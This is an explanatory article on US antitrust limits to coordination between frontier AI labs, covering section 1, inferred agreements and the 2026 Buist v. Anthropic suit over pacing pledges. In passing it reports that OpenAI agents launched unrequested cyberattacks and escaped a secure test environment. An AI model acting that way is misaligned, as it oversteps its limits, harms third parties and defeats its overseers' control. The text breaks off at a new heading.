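# Antitrust limits on coordination between competing AI developers

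## How competition law treats agreements between rival companies

Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts what competing companies may agree on. It applies to developers of artificial intelligence and has no general exception for agreements that serve safety or the public interest. The central American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. In September 2026, the leaders of four frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) publicly supported slowing the field down. Within a week, four subscribers filed an antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

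Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives two reasons for this condition: a lab that stops alone mostly changes which lab leads, and the labs that catch up may be the least careful. Public appeals have not solved this problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. The legal question is what several labs may say, ask for and do together if they believe that something they are all building is dangerous and each fears losing ground by acting alone.

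AI lab leaders differ on whether they need an antitrust exemption before coordinating on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He thought some of the necessary coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and suggested a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting, Fortune reported. Both may be right, because they may have had different actions in mind.

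"Coordination" between AI labs covers at least five kinds of agreement. Labs can sign a joint letter asking a government or the public for something. They can take a shared bargaining position by agreeing on the terms they will accept from a third party, such as a government customer. They can exchange information, though sharing a safety incident report is very different from sharing a planned release date. They can adopt a common standard, such as a set of tests every new model must pass. Or they can coordinate a slowdown, each holding back development on the understanding that the others will too. Of the five, a letter to a government has the strongest legal protection, and a slowdown is the most legally exposed.

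Other joint work is closer to ordinary research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also lists shared computing resources, jointly built models for safety evaluation, and tests of one another's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, when each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models.

### What section 1 prohibits

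Section 1 bans all agreements that restrain trade between American states or with other countries, whether the parties sign a contract or conspire in secret. Whoever brings the case must prove that there was an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained trade, and that it affected interstate or foreign commerce.

An understanding between two competitors counts as an agreement, even without a written contract. In a criminal case the agreement is itself the offence, so the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone acted on it. Because section 1 requires an agreement, a company that decides by itself to stop training a model does not violate it, whatever effect the decision has on the market.

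Felstead illustrates the boundary with a clause in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise only to stop competing would be unilateral, but assistance is harder to give without the rival's consent, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements. Carrying out the clause might well produce the agreement that section 1 requires. The later proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) avoid this problem because they consist of principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic has taken by itself, neither of which depends on a deal with a competitor.

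Taken literally, a ban on every restraint of trade would outlaw much normal business. Even a partnership restrains trade in some sense, since the partners stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. "Unreasonable" here means harmful to competition, so an agreement can be sensible in every other respect and still be unreasonable under the Act.

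The commerce element should give little trouble in a case about frontier labs, which sell the same subscriptions across the country and abroad.

A private plaintiff must also show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that comes from the damage to competition that makes the conduct illegal. In the leading case, *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a large company had bought failing bowling centres, and local rivals sued because they had expected to gain customers when those centres closed. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because, even if the purchases were unlawful, the rivals had lost the profit they would have made from less competition. A subscriber who complains that labs agreed to improve their products more slowly would still have to prove the harm, but it is the right kind of harm, because competition is supposed to keep quality up as well as prices down.

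### How courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable

Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal without requiring proof of harm or considering justifications. The rule covers practices that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", a formula from the courts that Feng (2022) quotes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets. Felstead adds agreements to limit output, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984).

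The per se rule applies mainly to horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between competitors, and is aimed at naked restraints, whose only function is to limit competition between the parties. Courts do not automatically condemn ancillary restraints, which are reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. For example, if two labs build a testing facility together and agree that neither will use the other's confidential data outside the facility, that limit is probably an ancillary restraint.

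Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule even when an agreement looks like one of the forbidden types. In *Board of Regents*, American colleges had a plan to limit the number of football games on television, which was plainly an output restriction. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because sports teams must agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, to have a game at all. It still struck the plan down after hearing the justifications. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and a lab could fairly argue that this is true of arrangements in AI.

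Most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, the test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff manages this, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint, such as a better product or lower costs.
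3. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by showing that substantially less restrictive rules would have achieved the same benefit.

The first step can decide the whole case. In *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), the federal government and several states challenged American Express contracts that barred merchants from steering customers towards other credit cards. After a trial, the district court found that the contracts raised the fees merchants paid. The Supreme Court ruled for American Express by five votes to four. The majority held that the plaintiffs should have considered merchants and cardholders together. It also held that they had not shown that card transactions were priced above a competitive level or that the number of transactions had fallen, and noted that the number had grown.

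Those contracts were between a company and its merchants, so the facts differ from those of an agreement among labs. But a plaintiff who challenged a slowdown under this test would face a similar problem, because AI products have kept improving and the plaintiff would have to show that they would have improved more without the agreement.

Defendants can also lose under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it in full to limits that colleges had jointly placed on benefits for student athletes, and the colleges lost. The colleges had also argued that the Sherman Act should not apply to them because schools are not commercial enterprises. The justices refused to create "a sort of judicially ordained immunity" and left that question to Congress, as the Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* recounts. A good motive is not a general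 defence either, because courts count only benefits to competition, and the Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competition itself endangers public safety.

A third test, the "quick look", falls between these two. If someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement hurts customers, a court may presume harm without a detailed market study and ask the defendants to justify themselves. The quoted phrase comes from *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which also shows how hard it can be to predict which test will apply. About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, which restricted how its members advertised discounts and quality. The FTC held the discount rules illegal per se and, in the alternative, illegal on a quick look. The appeals court rejected the per se ruling but accepted the quick look. The Supreme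 Court held that the rules needed closer examination, because patients cannot easily judge dental work and the rules might plausibly have protected them from misleading claims. It sent the case back and added that no sharp line separates restraints whose harm is obvious from those that need more study.

The choice of test matters greatly to a lab's lawyers. Under the per se rule, proving that the agreement exists is enough to establish a violation. The rule of reason lets the defendants explain what the agreement was for, although this may take years of litigation and a good deal of economic evidence.

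### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of enforcer can bring antitrust cases. Collins (2022) classifies them by the remedies each can obtain, in slides for an antitrust course at Georgetown.

| Enforcer | Law | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman and Clayton Acts | Prison terms and fines in criminal cases; court orders in civil ones |
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Orders to stop the conduct |
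| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law and their own state's | Court orders; damages on behalf of residents; criminal penalties under state law |
| Private plaintiffs | Federal and state antitrust law | Court orders; triple damages |

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition". It covers every violation of the Sherman Act and some other conduct, but only the FTC can sue under it. The Supreme Court held in *California Dental* that the FTC's authority extends to a nonprofit association that brings substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. Labs therefore cannot assume that working through a nonprofit industry body puts their agreements beyond the FTC's reach.

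Only the Justice Department can prosecute federal antitrust crimes. It generally reserves criminal cases for per se violations, according to its *Antitrust Statutes*. The maximum prison term is ten years. The maximum fine is $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a corporation, but it can rise to twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss if either amount is larger.

Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust cases, according to the FTC. *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, 2026) finds that almost all the Supreme Court decisions that significantly changed American antitrust law after the mid-1970s came out of private litigation. Subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue if a friendly federal administration declines to prosecute.

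The Clayton Act of 1914 entitles a successful private plaintiff to three times its actual loss. Liability is joint and several, so the plaintiff can collect the entire sum from any one of the companies that took part in the agreement. A company that pays more than its share has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute.

To illustrate the amounts involved, suppose several labs with a combined 10 million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, agree to hold back improvements for a year, and a court finds that the agreement reduced the subscriptions' value by 5%.

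- Payments over the year: 10 million × $20 × 12 = $2.4 billion
- Loss to subscribers: 5% of $2.4 billion = $120 million
- Trebled damages: 3 × $120 million = $360 million

Any one of the labs can be liable for the full $360 million, including damages for losses by its rivals' customers. Courts generally subtract the other labs' settlements after trebling the damages, so if there are four labs and three settle for $20 million each, the fourth still faces $300 million. In a criminal case over the same agreement, the rule allowing fines of up to twice the victims' loss would raise the maximum fine for each company from $100 million to $240 million.

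The 5% figure is the weak point in this calculation. To prove it, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and the defendants would call their own experts to testify that there was no difference.

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty alone deters cautious companies from cooperation that would probably survive a challenge. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. This is a guess, and the companies may have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. But they do have an incentive to be cautious, given who can sue and how much they can collect. Other jurisdictions have similar prohibitions, such as Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the FTC counts more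 than 130 competition agencies outside the United States.

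## When public statements amount to an agreement

Rivals who agree to limit competition rarely write the agreement down, so courts have to infer most such agreements from what the companies said and did. The evidence in the 2026 dispute is an essay, several social media posts and an executive's remark that three of the frontier labs had been working together for weeks, and nobody has produced a contract between the labs.

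### How courts infer an agreement

The closest precedent to this dispute is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to withhold their best films from cheaper cinemas unless those cinemas charged at least 25 cents and stopped showing the films in double bills. Every letter listed all eight distributors as recipients, so each knew that its competitors had received the same request. The distributors then imposed the conditions in several cities. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the request with each other.

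The Supreme Court inferred an agreement anyway. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone would have risked losing business to the other seven, but all eight could profit if they imposed them together. The Court also held that the distributors did not need to have agreed beforehand, as long as they knew someone was inviting them to act together and "gave their adherence to the scheme and participated in it".

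Similar behaviour without an invitation is weaker evidence. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the major distributors for newly released films, and all of them refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse, because downtown cinemas drew bigger audiences. The Court wrote that conscious parallelism "has not yet read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely", meaning that a plaintiff must still prove an agreement.

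Conscious parallelism means that rivals act alike because each watches the others, without any agreement. It is not unlawful in itself in the United States. The usual explanation comes from Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. Suppose one of two petrol stations on the same road raises its price, and the other follows because it expects that undercutting would start a price war. Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly forbid this, because it would have to order the second station to ignore its rival's price.

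Richard Posner, then also a law professor, disagreed in 1969. In his view, a company that raises its price makes an offer, and a rival that matches the price accepts that offer. Customers lose as much as they would from a secret deal. But the courts sided with Turner, and in 2015 Posner, by then an appeals court judge, wrote in *In re Text Messaging* that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act. So if Google sees that Anthropic has delayed a model and concludes that it can delay its own too, Google's delay is lawful, even though users of both products wait longer.

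In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a case about a herbicide maker that had cut off a discount distributor, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme designed to achieve an unlawful objective". The evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

Plaintiffs must now meet a version of this test before they see any of the defendants' documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers brought a class action alleging that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. They also quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that entering a neighbour's region "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar", but that this did not make it right.

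The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and the former monopolists had an obvious reason of their own to stay in their home territories. The majority worried that the cost of discovery, the stage at which defendants hand over internal records, can push companies into settling weak claims.

Plus factors are facts beyond parallel conduct that let a court infer an agreement. Courts have no fixed list of them, but they often ask whether the conduct would have hurt each company if the others had not joined in, whether the companies had talked privately beforehand, and whether they suddenly broke with past practice.

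The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, applies this test fairly strictly. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), several guitar makers had adopted minimum advertised prices during a period when they attended the same trade association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the case. It reasoned that pressure from a powerful retailer explained why each maker adopted the policy, and that attending meetings where people advocated the policy did not show that the makers had agreed with one another to adopt it.

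### Signalling in public

An unlawful agreement is still unlawful if companies carry it out in public. In the *Petroleum Products* litigation, several states accused oil companies of coordinating petrol prices, partly through public announcements. A company that intended to withdraw a discount from its dealers would publicise the decision, and its rivals could then do the same. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could treat these announcements as evidence of an agreement, because they seemed to have little use except to help the companies coordinate. An announcement is much weaker evidence if customers or the public have a real use for the information.

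The Justice Department made a similar argument about airlines in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing* (1992). Airlines filed their fares in a shared computer system and could set a future date for each fare to go on sale. According to the government, an airline would file an increase due to start weeks later and wait to see whether its rivals filed the same one. If they did not, it would withdraw or change the increase, often before any passenger had paid it. The airlines settled, so no court decided whether this exchange of filings was an agreement.

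The FTC can act even earlier. Under section 5 of the FTC Act it treats an "invitation to collude" as an unfair method of competition, whether or not the rival accepts. Two of its cases began with earnings calls, on which executives discuss results with investors:

- Valassis and News America were the two main American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call in 2004, the head of Valassis said that the company would stop pursuing its rival's customers at low prices, and would go back to the price war if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. Valassis settled with the FTC in 2006.
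- The head of U-Haul's parent company said on a call in 2008 that U-Haul would hold its truck rental prices up for a while and wait for Budget, its competitor, to follow. The FTC also accused him of telling managers to contact Budget directly. The company settled in 2010.

In both cases the rival was likely to be listening, and the speaker went into more detail than investors needed. Nearly all the FTC's cases of this type have settled, so courts have had little opportunity to rule on the theory, which private plaintiffs cannot use.

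### What the labs said in 2026

By late June, Anthropic had said in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors) that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. As Felstead recounts, the company thought a useful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same conditions and check on one another. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. Anthropic said it would spend the following months discussing ways to coordinate with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

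On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His plan had three steps. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check its safety practices. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

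The replies came the same day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded in agreement.

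Altman's post about not waiting for an exemption followed on Monday 14 September. The steps he described were OpenAI's own. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now writes an explicit safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. But Altman also said shared industry standards would lead to better results.

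*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on Friday 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of those services.

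The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement among the four companies to slow improvements to their competing products. On this theory, subscribers keep paying for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Whether the companies agreed to a slowdown is a separate question from whether the slowdown is an unreasonable restraint of trade.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani quotes the complaint. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

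The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public evidence. Stan notes that their filing contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and that every factual source is either an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies of 12 September as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

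Another allegation, if true, would matter more than the posts. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis by ChatGPT-5.6 that describes an alleged working group of competitors that had operated since July. An AI-written summary is poor authority for what a complaint contains, but the allegation would fit the weeks of work that Lehane confirmed.

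The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they went ahead anyway. They argue that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has required the conduct.

The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The companies did not immediately comment when the Associated Press contacted them the day after the filing. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on the complaint and no sign that the plaintiffs have dropped it.

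### Does the evidence show an agreement?

"I agree with Dario" can mean that Altman shares an opinion or that he is committing his company to something. The plaintiffs need the second meaning, because people at rival companies may hold and publish the same opinion, including that their industry ought to slow down.

The plaintiffs' best answer is *Interstate Circuit*, and they can point to much more than the subscribers in *Twombly* could. Amodei publicly invited his competitors to coordinate, and three of them responded favourably within a day. He also explained why none of them would want to slow down alone, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Supreme Court relied on much the same reasoning when it inferred an agreement among the film distributors, each of whom risked losing business by imposing the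 conditions alone. And if Lehane is right, three of the four companies had been in private contact for weeks.

The defendants can reply that the distributors changed how they did business, whereas the labs' leaders posted messages. Amodei described coordination on pace as a future step, some forms of which would need government support, so someone could endorse his whole essay without yet agreeing to slow anything. The only specific commitment Altman matched was access for evaluators.

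Recent news could also explain the timing. The industry had just been through the incident with OpenAI's agents, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Several executives who read the same news could independently reach the same conclusion, much as the guitar makers all gave in to the same retailer.

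Lehane's remark is therefore the most important piece of evidence and the vaguest. Labs that spend several weeks working together could be comparing methods for testing models or discussing when to start their next training runs. The Ninth Circuit held in *Kendall v. Visa* (2008) that antitrust plaintiffs must allege who did what, with whom, where and when. The plaintiffs can do this for the public posts, but for the private talks they can name only the participants and a rough period. A judge who reads the remark generously could let the case go to discovery, where internal messages would show what the labs had discussed.

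The waiver request is weaker evidence of an agreement than the plaintiffs suggest. People often ask permission before they act, and someone who had already made a secret deal would have little reason to publish an essay about its legal problems. In the *Text Messaging* case, a T-Mobile executive wrote to a colleague that the company's price increase was "colusive" [sic]. Posner's court still found no evidence of an agreement, because an employee's opinion of a price increase does not show that anyone arranged it with a competitor.

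**Definiteness.** Even if the leaders did commit to something, it is hard to say what. None of the public statements specifies a rate of progress, a start date, a limit on computing power or a penalty for noncompliance. A lab that wanted to comply would not know how much to slow down. Days after the essay, ABC News reported that competition and the pursuit of profit were still obstacles to a coordinated effort.

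The law does not require precise terms, however. The Supreme Court has long treated an agreement to raise prices as price fixing even if nobody named a figure, and an agreement to "go slower" might be similar. The plaintiffs could also argue that the evaluators provide a way to catch cheating, which cartels usually lack. Amodei called them "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". This makes Altman's matching pledge look less innocent, but a way to check compliance is of little use until there are commitments to check.

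A court has to ask whether each defendant joined the alleged agreement. The case is strongest against Anthropic, which made the proposal, and OpenAI, which matched part of it and confirmed the private work. The case against Google is weaker, based on a supportive reply from Hassabis and Lehane's inclusion of Google among the companies he named. The public evidence against Musk's SpaceXAI is little more than a three-word post, "Dario is right," which is weak proof of a commitment to restrain output. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI.

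**Injury and damages.** Slower improvement can count as antitrust injury, but the plaintiffs sued only six days after the alleged agreement. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, they paid about $39 million in those six days, and a 5% loss of value would be about $2 million before trebling. Even that estimate is generous to the plaintiffs. A new model takes months to train and test, so a decision to slow down on 12 September could hardly have made the products worse by 18 September.

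The defendants can therefore argue that nobody had lost anything when the case began. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the coordination started earlier, in July or before, though they would then have to show which releases it delayed. Courts are fairly lenient about the exact amount of damages, but only after a plaintiff has proved some loss.

An injunction is easier to justify than damages. The Clayton Act lets a private plaintiff seek one when a loss is only threatened, so the subscribers would not have to wait until the models fall behind. They would still have to prove the agreement, and the judge would have to specify what the companies must stop doing. An appeals court would overturn an order to stop agreeing with one another's essays, but it might uphold an order not to exchange training schedules if discovery showed that the companies had exchanged them.

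On the public evidence, the claims against Anthropic and OpenAI have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, mainly because of the private talks. The claim against SpaceXAI looks weak, and so does the demand for damages.

### Four kinds of pledge

How a lab words and arranges a promise to slow down affects whether a court will find an agreement.

| Pledge | What the lab does | Is there an agreement under section 1? |
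|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Announces that it will slow down whatever its rivals do | No |
| Conditional | Announces that it will slow down if its rivals do | Not until a rival accepts, in words or by conduct |
| Matched | Adopts the same limit after a rival announces one | Depends on whether each lab decided independently |
| Negotiated | Settles the terms with its rivals | Yes |

Labs sometimes pause training on their own. In late September, according to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. A pause that follows a company's own accident can be explained without an agreement between competitors.

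A conditional pledge is riskier because it invites a response. Anthropic's June statement resembles what Valassis told its investors because both companies said what they would do if a rival did the same. But Valassis was talking about prices and customers to an audience that had little need for the details, while Anthropic was writing for the public and governments about a danger that concerns them. Anthropic's statement also had no terms that a rival could simply accept. These differences make an FTC case unlikely to succeed, though a statement with a threshold and a starting date would be harder to defend.

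Under *Interstate Circuit*, the risk of private lawsuits begins if rivals slow down because they know that Anthropic will then do so too, since they are accepting an invitation by their conduct. A lab could reduce this risk by tying its promise to something other than its rivals' behaviour, such as the results of its own safety tests or the passage of a law. But it would then lose the assurance that it would not be slowing down alone, which made the original condition attractive.

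Matching is lawful if each lab makes its own decision and remains free to reverse it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, carried out their evaluator pledges differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that the company had given access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own scope. These differences suggest that each company made its own arrangements. They would be less reassuring if the companies had matched a limit on training after weeks of private talks about it.

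Labs might try to avoid a negotiated pledge by dealing only with a third party. In one design that Felstead discusses, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the safety tests and decides when everyone must pause. He considers this more defensible than a direct deal, but warns that one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. In *Interstate Circuit*, the film distributors also dealt separately with one outsider, yet the Court found an agreement among them because each knew that the plan depended on the others. Felstead adds that commitment, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause work, but would also prove that the labs had agreed to it.

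## Agreements to slow development or adopt common safety limits

If the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* prove that the labs agreed to slow down, the court must decide whether the agreement was unreasonable. The labs' obvious defence is that faster development would have been dangerous, but the Supreme Court refused to consider that kind of defence in 1978 and has not changed its position. The labs would have a stronger defence if they argued that their agreement improved competition, which is plausible for some safety agreements but hard to argue for a promise only to stop training.

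### Why slower progress can count like a higher price

Courts treat a naked agreement to limit output much like an agreement on price, because limiting output can raise prices even if competitors never discuss them. If oil producers agree to pump less, for example, buyers compete for the remaining oil and the price rises. Reducing quality has a similar effect, since customers get a worse product for the same money. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a refusal to compete over the "package of services" harms customers no less than a refusal to compete over price.

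The same reasoning applies to innovation, although courts have decided far fewer cases about it. Someone who subscribes to Claude or ChatGPT is partly paying for future improvements, and competition between labs is one reason these come quickly.

A safety purpose does not change how the law classifies an agreement. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford to continue safety research. This could still be price fixing. If one lab agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing a market.

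A pause in training is harder to classify. The labs would keep selling their existing models, and if they used the idle training chips to serve customers, they could sell more than before, perhaps at lower prices. A court that measures output by quantity sold might hesitate to call this an output restriction. The plaintiffs would answer that the relevant product is the next model, which the labs have agreed not to make. That argument is strong if the labs stop training altogether, but weaker if they only add a few weeks of testing.

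### The engineers' safety defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, some 12,000 of whom worked as consultants on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics banned competitive bidding. An engineer could not give potential clients information that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer, and had to withdraw if a client insisted. The client was supposed to pick an engineer by reputation and then negotiate a fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could try another engineer.

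The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban protected the public. It said that designing an efficient structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, while a wasteful design is quick and cheap to produce. Engineers who had to underbid one another, it argued, would skimp on the design work, and some of what they built would be dangerous.

The trial court made no finding on whether price competition had ever led to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have considered that question, and held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that it was right not to.

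Justice John Paul Stevens explained that under the rule of reason a court asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so defendants cannot justify a restraint on other grounds, however reasonable. The Society's defence helped the government on that question, because the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees higher than they would have been under bidding. Stevens called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

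Stevens wrote that Congress, in passing the Act, had already judged that competition improves quality and safety as well as price. The Court was willing to assume that this judgment is sometimes wrong, but an industry that considers itself an exception has to persuade Congress, which has exempted farm cooperatives and insurers, among others, from parts of the Act. The Court made no exception for the danger of bad engineering. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act.

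The Society also pointed out that Congress required federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like the Society's own. The Court replied that one customer's decision to ignore price does not entitle sellers to impose it on all other customers.

The argument for pacing is that competition makes each lab hurry and hurried work is dangerous, so the labs should agree to compete less. This is similar to the engineers' argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*. Under that decision, a lab may decide by itself to be slow and careful, and a customer may insist on buying from such a lab, but the labs may not jointly make that choice for all their customers.

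The decision leaves a little room for joint safety rules. In a footnote, the Supreme Court noted that lower courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety, as long as they had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to protecting the public or the seller. But the case it cited involved a manufacturer that barred its wholesalers from selling professional salon products to the general public, not an agreement between competitors.

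Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but thought the majority had gone too far. He wrote that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and still be important to the profession. He would have struck down the engineers' ban as much too broad, because it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project before asking for a price. A lab could use this opinion to defend a narrow limit, though only two of the eight justices who took part supported it.

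The Court also upheld an order that stopped the Society from adopting any official statement that competitive bidding was unethical, though the government accepted that the engineers could still lobby. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from this part of the ruling because he thought the order violated the Society's freedom of speech. Labs that lost an antitrust case might similarly lose some of their freedom to issue joint statements against racing.

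### Dentists, college sports and the public good

In the 1970s, dental insurers in Indiana tried to save money by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To check what a patient needed, they asked dentists to send in X-rays. Some dentists who disliked this formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists in 1976 and forbade its members to comply. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

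The Federation argued that an X-ray is a poor basis for judging a treatment, and that insurers who relied on X-rays would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Federation. It applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, partly because it had been slow to apply the per se rule to the rules of professional associations. Even under the rule of reason, the FTC did not need a detailed market study or proof that treatment had become more expensive, because it had shown that insurers in those two areas could not get the X-rays they wanted. The Court rejected the argument about quality of care as essentially the same one the engineers had made.

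The Court also noted that the Federation had no evidence of harm to any patient, and did not quite rule out that concern for patients could justify such a restraint in other circumstances. Labs would have better evidence than the dentists did, such as the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026. But relying on half a sentence in an opinion that otherwise rejects the defence would be risky.

The dentists also argued that the insurers were breaking Indiana law by letting unlicensed staff evaluate X-rays. The Court found no support for this in Indiana law and added that a practice's illegality does not by itself justify competitors colluding to prevent it. So if one lab broke a safety law, its rivals could not rely on that law to justify punishing it together.

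In *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court treated the question as settled, citing the engineers' case as one of two examples of how regularly it refuses special treatment to restraints that serve a social objective.

Yet *Alston* also contains some of the best language for a lab trying to avoid the per se rule. The Court wrote that judges should take special care not to condemn a type of restraint per se until they have "considerable experience" with it and can predict that they would strike it down in almost every case. American courts have no experience with agreements to pause AI training, although they have plenty with cartels.

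The Court also cited a case about a moving company whose joint venture had around 6% of the market. If such a small venture raised its prices, customers would go elsewhere. For the same reason, a pause among a few minor labs would be fairly safe under antitrust law, but it would do very little to reduce the danger from AI. An effective pause has to include the leading labs, and an agreement among them can hurt customers.

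### The smog case

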